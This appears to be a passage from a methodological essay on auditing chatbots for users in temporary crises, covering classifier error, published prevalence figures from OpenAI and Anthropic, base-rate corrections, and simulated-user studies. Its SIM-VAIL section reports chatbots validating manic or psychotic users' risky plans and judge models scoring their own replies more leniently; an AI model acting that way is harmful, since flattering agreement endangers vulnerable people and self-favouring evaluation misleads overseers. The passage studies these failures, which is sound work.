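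People who are grieving can write calm messages. For example, Mara might ask which documents the bank needs to close her late brother's account. Her message shows that someone has died but contains no distress, so a distress classifier would be right not to flag it. An auditor looking for grief would do better to look for mentions of a death. A single mention of the funeral gives an approximate start date for the grief, which the auditor can then apply to later conversations, even those on unrelated topics. This method would miss anyone who never mentions the death.

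The only signs of drunkenness in a conversation may be typing errors and a late hour. Both are weak evidence. People also mistype because they are tired or dyslexic, are writing in a second language, or are using a phone on a bus. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' substance category covers cravings, withdrawal and distress about being unable to stop. A user who is cheerfully drunk and about to message a former partner has none of these. Binge drinking could fall under risk-taking, but only if the user reports it.

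Researchers have looked for drunkenness in recorded speech and for signs of mania in the rhythm of typing on a phone. An ordinary chat log contains neither sound nor keystroke timing, so methods that rely on them would not transfer to it directly.

Comparing a user's activity with their own usual pattern may be more promising. Mara's 90 messages on one Saturday night are unusual for her, whatever their content. The comparison would suggest that something had changed, but not whether the cause was wine, insomnia, mania or an urgent deadline. It would also fail for a new user, who has no usual pattern yet.

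### Three reasons for a missed state

A classifier can miss distress because the user never expressed it, as when a grieving user asks only for a recipe. It can also miss distress because the message is ambiguous, such as "Nah, might as well finish it", or because experts disagree about the label. For example, one expert may call an intense worry an anxiety crisis while another does not. A better model helps only with ambiguity, and only if something in the conversation resolves it. Resolving disagreement requires a clearer definition of the label, and detecting unexpressed distress requires evidence from outside the text.

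An auditor can estimate how much each cause matters by having experts read the whole conversation. Suppose 100 users reported, when they wrote their messages, that they were temporarily vulnerable, and a classifier missed 60 of them.

| Experts' view after reading the whole conversation | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| They agree that the state is visible | 40 | 15 |
| They disagree | 0 | 10 |
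| They agree that nothing is visible | 0 | 35 |

The classifier's true sensitivity is 40%. But an auditor without the users' own reports would probably validate it against the experts' agreed labels and find that it caught 40 of 55 cases, or 73%. The 35 users who showed no signs of distress would count as correctly unflagged. Published sensitivities based on expert labels have the same limitation, because they measure how well a classifier finds states that experts can see in the text.

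A perfect model would find the 15 clear cases that this one missed, raising the true sensitivity to 55%. A clearer definition might add up to ten disputed cases and raise it to as much as 65%. The auditor would have to find the other 35 cases by asking users how they are while the state lasts, as the phone studies of suicidal thoughts do.

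## Counts of distressed users in deployed chatbots

Chatbot companies can run distress classifiers on far more conversations than outside researchers will see. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates of how often signs of a crisis appear in ordinary use. The estimates don't depend on who reaches a hospital or which posts a benchmark includes. But each covers about a week, and neither company has reported whether those people were still in crisis the week after.

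### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three kinds of distress, by user and by message.

| Type | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%: possible signs of an emergency | 0.01%: possible signs of an emergency |
| Suicide | 0.15%: explicit signs of possible planning or intent | 0.05%: explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
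| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15%: possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.03%: possible signs of heightened attachment |

OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, such as a user writing that their family would be better off without them, while its figure of 0.15% of weekly users includes only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent. The share of weekly users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI has not published it.

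Writers who repeat the figures can easily confuse the two definitions. *AI in Psychotherapy* first quotes both correctly, but then applies "explicit or implicit suicidal ideation or intent" to the 1.3 million weekly users as well. It also reports 2.4 million messages a week with signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.01% of the 2.4 billion messages it starts from is 240,000.

For psychosis and mania the two definitions match, so the figures can be combined. If the flagged users wrote as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages (0.01 ÷ 0.07) showed signs of either condition. Because OpenAI rounds its figures, the true ratio could be anywhere from one in four to one in 15. If these users wrote five times as much as others, the ratio would be about one in 35. The classifier probably did not flag most of what they wrote that week, so an auditor who examined only the replies to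 flagged messages would miss most of the replies these users received.

The three rows can't be added together because some users show more than one kind of distress. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

No company appears to have published newer rates of this kind. In its August 2026 story about Sophie Rottenberg, NPR still used the 0.15% figure, multiplying it by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. The same calculation with the 800 million users ChatGPT had in October 2025 gives 1.2 million. The increase comes entirely from user growth, because NPR assumed the rate had stayed the same.

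OpenAI's figures don't give a harm rate either. The company estimates that a model update made replies 65% less likely to fall short of its guidelines, both for suicide and for psychosis and mania, but it does not publish what share fell short before the update. If that share was 30%, a 65% cut would leave 10.5% of replies falling short; if it was 3%, about 1% would.

### Anthropic's vulnerability scale

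Anthropic's estimate comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of how often conversations with its chatbot, Claude, could disempower users. Disempowering users here means distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act in ways that don't fit their values.

The study used a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation on several four-level scales. One scale measured the user's vulnerability, defined as a state of reduced capacity for independent judgement that makes the user more susceptible to harm. This definition is close to that of vulnerability as a temporary state,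 but it does not require the state to end.

The model's instructions include four examples for each level. The table shows two from each level, sorted here by how long the condition is likely to last.

| Level | Likely to pass | Likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nerves before a performance review | Type 1 diabetes, well managed for 15 years |
| Mild | A breakup three weeks ago, with friends helping | Fibromyalgia, with good medical care and a supportive partner |
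| Moderate | Panic attacks before work for the past month | Round-the-clock care for a mother with advanced Alzheimer's |
| Severe | Two weeks shut indoors, with thoughts of self-harm | No friends, and no contact with family for two years |

The scale avoids some of the mistakes of a fixed label. A user who has largely recovered from a car accident three years ago scores "none", though his medical record would still list the accident and the therapy that followed. But a high score does not show that the vulnerability is temporary. Of the two severe examples, the first person may be well in a month, while the second has already been isolated for two years. The scale also uses age as a fixed label, since the model is instructed to rate users under 18 about one level higher than adults in the same situation.

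The model may infer distress that the user doesn't express, as in the instructions' example of a relative's recent diagnosis of serious illness. By the same reasoning, Mara's question about closing her late brother's bank account could count as a sign of vulnerability. Her recipe request ten days after the funeral would still be rated "none", because the model rates each conversation separately. None of the 16 examples describes a manic user or someone who is drunk for one night.

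About one in 300 of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 5,000, showed severe vulnerability. The researchers analysed 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, about 2% of the sample.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose with each level of vulnerability. Of all the company data, this comes closest to a harm rate for each state. But the same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same text, so one rating could have influenced the other. Topic may also explain part of the rise. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had this potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software, and people in distress probably write more about relationships than about software. The researchers did not link conversations by user, so they could not compare the same person's vulnerable and calm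 conversations, as a case-crossover study would.

### How accurate the ratings are

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 labels, only 50 of them for vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Two raters choosing among four levels at random would come within one level of each other 62.5% of the time, so the 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem.

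Errors of one level can also greatly distort the rate of severe vulnerability. If 2,600 of the roughly 5,000 severe ratings should have been moderate, the correct rate would be less than half the published one, even though the model would have rated fewer than a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe.

The first model, which discarded irrelevant conversations, also made mistakes. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had submitted with feedback, it discarded 9% of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe for vulnerability or a related risk factor, such as attachment to the chatbot. Correcting for the same loss in the main sample would raise the rate from one in 300 to about one in 270. But feedback conversations are not typical, so the loss in the main sample may have been different.

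Sharma and colleagues also applied the ratings to more than 500,000 feedback conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that vulnerability became substantially more common. They doubt that users' lives got that much harder. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different mix of people may have started sending feedback. A company's count of distressed users can therefore rise even if the number of people in distress stays the same.

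### Why the two companies' rates can't be compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.15% | About 0.33% |
| Unit | Users active in a given week | Conversations |
| What counts | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Severe vulnerability, including any suicidal thoughts, an active eating disorder or complete isolation |
| Date | Published in October 2025 | 12 to 19 December 2025 |

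Anthropic counts many conditions that OpenAI's figure leaves out, so the top row does not show that Claude's users are in crisis twice as often as ChatGPT's. The users also differ. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be adults, and about 40% of the conversations in the December sample concerned software development.

Even with identical definitions, a share of conversations can't be compared directly with a share of users. If a million users averaged ten conversations each in a week, and 0.33% of those conversations showed severe vulnerability, there would be 33,000 severe conversations. If each came from a different person, 3.3% of users would be severely vulnerable that week. The share would be 0.33% if each of those people had ten severe conversations, and less than 0.1% if each had 40. The same conversation rate is therefore compatible with a user rate well above or well below OpenAI's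 0.15%.

Real users differ at least that much in how often they use a chatbot. The logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain 4,761 conversations from 19 people, or about 250 each. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. It found that about 6% of people asked for personal advice, but did not measure how many were in crisis.

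Keeping only one conversation per user stops heavy users from dominating the results, but it doesn't show how many people were ever in a crisis. If an auditor kept one of Mara's 60 conversations at random, there would be a 25 in 60 (42%) chance that it came from her period of acute grief, so the auditor would probably count her as a calm user.

Other published figures are even further apart. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. They suggest that such figures may measure different things because their definitions differ. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they propose sorting conversations into crises, requests for clinical help, and general emotional use.

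Shared tiers would make the definitions easier to compare, but companies would still have to report the same unit over the same period. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that others can use them on other chatbots. If OpenAI applied them to a random week of ChatGPT conversations, the two companies would at least be measuring the same thing in the same unit.

### From a weekly rate to a yearly one

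OpenAI's weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI flags 0.07% of them each week for possible psychosis or mania. The yearly share is 0.07% if the company always flags the same people, and about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%) if it flags entirely new people every week.

The yearly total is probably in between. If each person has one episode that appears in four consecutive weekly counts, a quarter of the people flagged in any week are new, or 0.0175% of all users. Over the year, the company would flag 0.07% of users in the first week and another 0.0175% in each of the other 51 weeks, for a total of about 1%.

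| How long each person stays flagged | Newly flagged each week | Flagged at least once in the year | People, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All year | None | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| 17 weeks | 0.004% | 0.28% | 2.5 million |
| 4 weeks | 0.0175% | 0.96% | 8.7 million |
| 1 week | 0.07% | 3.64% | 32.8 million |

Prevalence, here the share of users in the state during a given week, is 0.07% in every row. The second column shows incidence, the rate of new episodes. An auditor must know both to work out how many people need protection over a year.

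The assumed four weeks may be too short. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from chatbot users and people who knew them. Symptoms lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that gave a duration. The middle half ranged from 1.5 months, which would put the yearly share at about 0.6%, to nine months, which would put it at about 0.2%. These durations are only a rough guide to mania or psychosis. Only 16 of the 185 reports mentioned mania, although 102 mentioned delusions. People may also be more likely to report long and serious episodes, while 30 reports described ongoing symptoms, whose final duration was not yet known.

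The calculation depends on how long a person stays in the count, which may be shorter than the episode. The man in Shah and Morrin's case report had "no ChatGPT" in his hospital care plan. He would have disappeared from OpenAI's weekly figure while still being treated for mania, and an auditor could have mistaken his absence for recovery.

Prevalence can also change when incidence does not. If a new version of a chatbot kept people in an episode for eight weeks instead of four, the weekly share would eventually double to 0.14%, even with the same number of people becoming ill. A reader might wrongly conclude that twice as many people were becoming ill.

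A company could narrow the range by also publishing the share of this week's flagged users whom it flagged last week. That share would be 100% in the first row of the table, 94% in the second, 75% in the third and zero in the last. The share would be harder to interpret if people moved in and out of the count during a single episode, so the company should also report how many of this week's flagged users it had flagged at any time in the previous few months.

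Real user numbers vary more than in this example. Mara opens the chatbot about five times a month, so in some weeks she isn't an active user. Someone who uses it daily appears in all 52 weekly totals. Weekly rates therefore give more weight to frequent users than a yearly count of people would.

### When true cases are rare

This arithmetic assumes that the classifier labels messages correctly. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from someone in crisis, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million messages then contain 100 true cases, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 messages, or about 1,000.

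| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No crisis | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,090 flags, 90 are correct, a precision of about 8%. A company that counted flags would report 1,090 cases instead of 100, about 11 times the true number.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It does not give its system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the published rates for errors. If the 0.01% figure is the uncorrected share of messages flagged, the specificity must be at least about 99.99%, because a less specific system would wrongly flag more messages than that. Even then, almost all of the flags could be right, or almost all could be wrong.

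False flags can result from a classifier's design as well as from random error. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes a classifier on Claude.ai that flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. Either one triggers a banner with crisis resources. Showing a novelist a banner she doesn't need does little harm, but the number of banners shown would not reliably measure how many people are in crisis.

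Errors also accumulate when an auditor counts people instead of messages. With a specificity of 99.9% and independent errors, a calm user who sends 50 messages in a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, compared with about 1% for a calm user who sends ten. An auditor who counted everyone with a flagged message would report far too many people in crisis, and many of them would be calm users who send a lot of messages.

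Low precision also makes differences in harm look smaller. Suppose 10% of replies are harmful when the user is in a crisis and 1% when the user is calm. Only 8% of the 1,090 flagged messages come from users in a crisis, so about 1.7% of the replies to flagged messages would be harmful. An auditor who compared flagged with unflagged messages would find a difference of less than twofold, although the true difference between crisis and calm is tenfold.

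### Correcting the count

If an auditor knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, it is possible to work backwards from the flags to the true prevalence. The share of messages that the classifier flags is

share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

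prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the share flagged is 0.00109 and the correction recovers the right answer:

(0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00009 ÷ 0.899 = 0.0001, or 100 cases per million

This works only because the specificity is known exactly. The next table shows what happens if the auditor's value is off by 0.01 percentage points.

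| Specificity the auditor assumes | Estimated cases per million |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | 211 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 100 |
| 99.89% | −11 |

At 99.89%, the auditor expects about 1,100 false flags, which is more than the classifier's total number of flags. The estimated number of users in crisis is therefore negative, and an auditor who rounded it up to zero would report that nobody was in crisis.

An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the auditor assumed 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 100 to about 113 cases per million.

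Measuring a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points would require checking about 380,000 calm messages. Even then, the value might soon change, because it depends on what people are writing about. The classifier could easily produce more false flags than usual in a week when many students are writing essays about *Hamlet*.

### What an auditor can do

An auditor can avoid the correction by having people label a random sample of messages, but rare cases hardly ever turn up in one. In 5,000 random messages from the example, there is a 61% chance of finding no crisis. If the auditor finds none, the usual 95% upper limit is three cases per 5,000, or 600 per million, which is six times the true rate.

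The same 5,000 labels are more useful if they cover every flagged message. Suppose people label all 1,090 of those, plus 3,910 drawn at random from the 998,910 that the classifier left unflagged. They would find the 90 true cases among the flagged messages but probably none in the random sample, because only ten true cases are spread over nearly a million unflagged messages.

The auditor then has to reweight the results. Each flagged message represents itself, while each message in the unflagged sample represents about 255. If people found one case in the unflagged sample, the estimate would be 90 + 255 = 345. If they found none, it would be 90, but the upper limit for missed cases would still be about 770. An accurate report would therefore give a range of about 90 to 860 cases per million. The lower end is reliable if the labels are right, and the width of the range comes almost entirely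 from unflagged messages that nobody has read.

To bring the upper limit for missed cases down to 100, people would have to label about 30,000 unflagged messages and find no crisis. At 20 seconds a message, that would take about 170 hours. If the labellers wrongly marked even 0.1% of the calm messages as crises, they would record about 30 false cases, which reweighting would scale up to about 1,000. A second person should therefore check every crisis found in the unflagged sample.

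If the classifier gives a score, the auditor can use it to make better use of the review hours. Missed cases are more likely among messages that scored just below the threshold than among those that scored far below it, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet. The auditor can sample a larger share of the first group and a smaller share of the second, then reweight each group separately. The sample still has to include some of the lowest-scoring messages, because otherwise the auditor would be assuming that they contain no crises.

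These methods estimate how many messages come from people whose crisis a reader can recognise. To estimate how many people are affected and for how long, the auditor would have to sample users instead of messages and read each user's conversations over several months. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a random sample of 1,000 weekly users would contain, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania, so the auditor would also have to add flagged users and reweight the results in the same way.

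## Experiments that assign a vulnerability to a simulated user

A simulated user is a language model or script that plays a person with a given condition to test a chatbot. Few of a chatbot's weekly users show signs of mania, but an auditor can simulate 1,000 users with mania in a day. The auditor writes the condition into the instructions, so nobody has to recognise it from the messages, and no real person suffers if the chatbot replies badly.

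With simulated users, the auditor also doesn't have to sample about 17,000 real replies to get 100 that involve a crisis, as in the earlier example. But the auditor has to show that the simulated users write like real people in crisis.

### Thirty profiles and nine chatbots

Weilnhammer and colleagues took this approach in SIM-VAIL, the audit of 810 conversations that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which replies that seem supportive strengthen the thinking that makes a user vulnerable. For example, a chatbot that praises a manic user's energy may encourage him to sleep even less and come back with bigger plans.

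In each conversation, one language model plays the user, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third scores the replies. The simulated user's instructions combine one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment) with one of six intents. The user may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, support a risky action, excuse avoidance, become a main source of support, play down symptoms or glorify them. For instance, a manic user with the risky-action intent is excited about a large bet or a sudden career change and presents it as urgent and obviously right.

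Five vulnerabilities and six intents make 30 profiles. A model played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, which gives the 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the model playing the user decided that the chatbot had failed. The judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on the 13 kinds of risk and then scored each conversation as a whole, producing over 90,000 scores.

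The simulated users were also adversarial. They had instructions to stay in character while trying to make the chatbot fail, although they could not ask for explicit methods of self-harm or violence. A real manic user may press just as hard, but without that aim.

### Scores by profile

The broadest score, for "concerning behaviour", was highest with psychotic and manic users, lower with depressed and insecurely attached ones, and lowest with users who had OCD. Results also varied with the user's intent, and chatbots did worst when users glorified their condition, wanted to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky action. Chatbots were fairly safe with users who had OCD, except when those users wanted to depend on them or wanted help with a risky action.

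At least 482 of the 810 conversations (60%) contained a reply that scored 7 or more. Of the nine chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The newest of the nine came out in September 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

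These averages don't show how often replies were harmful. A chatbot would average 4 if every conversation scored 4, or if two-thirds scored 1 and one-third scored 10. To get a harm rate, an auditor has to choose a score above which a reply counts as harmful and report the share of replies above it.

### How risk built up over a conversation

Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, and the rise was steepest with manic and psychotic users. A conversation could stop as soon as the chatbot failed, so a plain average of the ninth replies would leave out many of the chatbots that had already done badly. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore filled in each missing turn with the last observed score, which assumes that a chatbot never recovers after failing.

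An anonymous reviewer objected to that assumption in the *Peer Review File* published with the article. In response, the researchers continued the stopped conversations to ten exchanges. Scores for whole conversations rose by only 0.23 points on average, and 83.5% of conversations kept the same broad pattern, such as a gradual rise or a recovery. The filled-in scores therefore probably did not create the trend.

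The same reviewer pointed out that ten exchanges are few compared with the thousands in some recent tragedies, and the researchers accepted this as a limitation. The 13-year-old in Aquilina's case report wrote to her chatbot for three months, and no conversation in SIM-VAIL could reproduce contact that long.

To test whether one bad reply leads to others, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was 0.68 points less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and its reply five exchanges later was still 0.42 points less concerning. Replies within a conversation are therefore not independent, so 100 replies from ten conversations would give an auditor less evidence than one reply from each of 100 conversations.

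### Checks on the judge and the simulated users

In the preprint, one psychiatrist, who was also an author, did the only human check on the scores. One reviewer found this unconvincing, and the journal's editors asked for more. The researchers then recruited 27 doctors, who gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. The doctors' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation between ratings from two doctors who rated the same exchange was only 0.41.

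The judge thus agreed with individual doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other. Single ratings are noisy, so both figures understate how well the judge would match a panel. If the doctors' errors were independent, the judge's correlation with the average of a very large panel would be about 0.49 ÷ √0.41, or a respectable 0.77. However, the doctors were not necessarily experts on mania. Only 11 of the 27 disclosed a specialty, and nine of those were family or general doctors.

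The doctors also rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine, and 1% as clearly artificial. They judged whether they could imagine a real person sending the message, and a message can meet that standard even if few manic people write that way.

The doctors and the judge that scored single exchanges saw one user message and one reply, without the earlier conversation. Encouragement to start a company tonight looks much worse if the user said four turns earlier that he hadn't slept since Tuesday. When the reviewer asked how much context would change the scores, the researchers replied that testing this would cost too much. They did find that a conversation's average turn score closely followed the score the judge gave the whole conversation after seeing all of it.

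The researchers also tested whether models favour their own replies. They had four of the tested chatbots act as judges, and each scored its own conversations about 0.9 points lower, on average, than the other three did. They say that no model judged itself in the main audit. This is true of the scores for whole conversations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine chatbots under test, scored the single exchanges. This probably had only a small effect, because its bias in its own favour was only 0.21 points.

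### Episodes played as fixed labels

A simulated user in SIM-VAIL keeps the same condition throughout the conversation. The general instructions describe a person with "specific mental-health traits", and none of the 30 profiles includes an instruction to calm down, sleep or get worse. The assigned condition therefore works as a fixed label, G(u), even when it is temporary in real life.

The simulated user's messages can still change. After the researchers substituted a safer reply, simulated users pressed slightly less hard for what they wanted. But they had been instructed to keep pressing, when a real person might have stopped for the night. Because of those instructions, the researchers drew no firm conclusion from the change.

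The instructions for each profile, which Weilnhammer and colleagues published in full, allow a rough sorting of the five vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerability | What the instructions describe | Episode or standing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mania | Elevated mood, little sleep, urgent plans | Episode |
| Depression | Hopelessness, withdrawal, cancelled plans | Could be either |
| Psychosis | A belief that one is being watched or has a special gift | Could be either |
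| OCD | Intrusive thoughts, checking and cleaning rituals | Standing disorder |
| Insecure attachment | Fear of abandonment, jealousy, testing a partner | Lasting tendency |

Only the six manic profiles clearly describe episodes. The depressed and psychotic profiles give no start date, so they would fit someone who has been ill for a month or for ten years. No profile describes a drunk or newly bereaved user.

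The simulated users differed in what they said as well as in how long their conditions last. A manic user offers an exciting plan for the chatbot to praise, while a user with OCD asks whether a frightening thought makes him a bad person. Mania may have scored high and OCD low because the manic user is easier to agree with, rather than because chatbots treat temporary states worse.

### One reply judged for different people

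A reply can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about health and money, such as how to lose weight without a gym or whether to pay off debt before investing. People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

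GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the client. OpenAI's o3 model then scored each answer for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once with each client's profile. The researchers did not check o3's scores against those of human experts.

| Chatbot and topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
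|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

The same answers scored about two points lower when the judge was told that the user was highly vulnerable. Part of that gap may come from the judge's instructions, which allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability. If the judge always subtracted the point, that would explain about half the gap.

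One of the two published examples is convincing. It concerns Aisha, a 17-year-old who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. The chatbot, told only that someone wants to lose weight, recommends eating fewer calories than one burns and weighing oneself once or twice a week, and it mentions disordered eating only at the end. This advice could trigger a relapse for Aisha.

The other example is weaker. James has $3,500 of credit card debt and receives a small inheritance, which the chatbot suggests putting into savings while he decides what to do. If the card charges 20% and the savings account pays 4%, leaving $3,500 there would cost him about $47 a month. But the next step in the chatbot's advice is to pay off expensive debt.

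### What changed when users disclosed more

Real users often mention their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. In one version they chose the facts professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and in the other they chose the facts regular chatbot users said they would most likely mention.

For highly vulnerable clients, the safety score rose from about 3 to almost 4 but stayed about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. With five relevant facts, the gap for Claude Sonnet 4's financial advice shrank from 1.74 to 0.89 points. The choice of facts made no significant difference, because the two lists of facts largely overlapped. On health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five.

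People may disclose less in practice than they say they would. The participants were also only imagining what they might ask, rather than asking it while drunk or in despair. Someone in either state may leave out an illness they would normally mention, even though that is when mentioning it matters most.

### Lasting and temporary facts in a profile

Each of Kempermann and colleagues' profiles has 14 entries. Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and technical literacy change slowly or not at all. Income, debt, savings, occupation, family situation, location and social network can change within months, sometimes overnight, but they describe circumstances rather than a person's state of mind. Health status is the only entry that clearly could record either a lasting trait, such as a lifelong disability, or a temporary state of mind, such as last week's panic attacks.

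The profiles do include some information about temporary states. According to their health entries, Aisha's weight has only recently recovered and James is under stress. But the vulnerability level combines everything in the profile. Aisha also has no income, no savings and only one close friend, so it is impossible to tell from her low score how much of the danger comes from her recent anorexia. Testing a profile of the same girl three years later, with everything else unchanged, would help to answer that.

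### Changing only the state

To isolate the effect of a temporary state, an auditor would simulate the same person making the same request and vary only that state. For example, two versions of a simulated user, Mara, both lost a brother a month ago. One mentions that she has spent the evening watching television, and the other that she has drunk most of a bottle of wine. Each then sends the same message: "Write to my boss that I quit. I'll send it now."

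The auditor collects a reply to each version and has a judge score each reply for both versions. In this invented result, higher scores mean safer replies.

| | Judged for sober Mara | Judged for drunk Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Reply written to sober Mara | 6 | 3 |
| Reply written to drunk Mara | 5 | 4 |

The reply written to sober Mara is three points less safe for drunk Mara, who is more likely to send it and regret it. The chatbot adapts by suggesting that she wait until morning, which raises the score by one point. An auditor who compared only the reply each Mara received would see scores of 6 and 4, but would miss that the chatbot adapted and that it should have adapted more.

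One pair proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. The auditor would repeat the test with many people and requests, and keep the two openings equally long so that length could not explain a difference in the answers. It would also help to vary how clearly Mara reveals that she is drunk, from saying so to making a few typing errors.

Neither study runs this experiment. SIM-VAIL included healthy users with the same six intents, and chatbots treated them more safely, but they were different people with different requests. For example, a psychotic user might want to confront someone he believes is watching him, while a healthy user wants to confront a friend over a misunderstanding. The healthy users' instructions also ruled out any crisis, so the stakes were lower.

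Another SIM-VAIL experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a temporary state. The researchers took the user message just before the first reply that scored at least 7 and rewrote it so that the same person sounded calmer and more open to help. They had the chatbot generate new replies to both versions, and its replies to the calmer one were much less concerning. However, the rewritten message also put less pressure on the chatbot to agree, so the request had changed along with the user's apparent state. The earlier messages also still came from the more agitated user.

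Kempermann and colleagues keep the question the same but change the user's whole profile. Their first experiment measures how much less safe an answer is for a different user, like the first row of Mara's table. Their second measures how much the chatbot adapts when it knows more about the user. An auditor could use the same method for a temporary state by writing two profiles that differ only in that state.

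### From simulated users to real ones

Even this experiment would miss part of the danger, because a temporary state also changes what people ask for. Sober Mara might never ask for help with quitting. To estimate the harm done while people are drunk, an auditor would need real conversations to learn what drunk users request and how often.

Simulated users also tend to disclose their state more clearly than real ones. SIM-VAIL instructs one manic user to say that rest and caution are for ordinary people, and Kempermann and colleagues' users state up to five facts about themselves before asking anything. A model playing a grieving woman is unlikely to ask for a soup recipe without mentioning her grief. A chatbot that responds well to such clear signs could still miss the same state in a real user who gives fewer.

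The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. SIM-VAIL tested the chatbots through an interface for software developers, without the consumer products' memory or some of their safety features. Memory could matter a great deal for temporary states. A chatbot that remembers Mara's grief might reply more carefully in April, but it might also keep treating her as bereaved in December, when she is planning a holiday.

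A simulation also cannot show how common a state is, because the auditor decides how many simulated users are in it. Suppose that 40% of a chatbot's replies to manic users are harmful, compared with 4% of its replies to drunk users. If one in 10,000 replies goes to a manic user and one in 500 goes to a drunk user, a million replies would include 40 harmful ones to manic users and 80 to drunk users, even though the harm rate is much lower for drunk users.

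SIM-VAIL's scores can't be used as harm rates in such a calculation either, because its simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, cautions against treating the results as estimates of how often concerning exchanges happen in ordinary use.

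## Studies that follow users before, during and after a crisis

The simulated users in SIM-VAIL stay manic or depressed throughout a conversation. Real crises begin and end, so an auditor has to follow the same user across many conversations to compare a chatbot's replies before, during and after a crisis. No published study appears to have done this for a large group of real users with independent records of when their crises occurred. The studies below each supply part of what such an audit would need.

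### One man's panic attacks over three years

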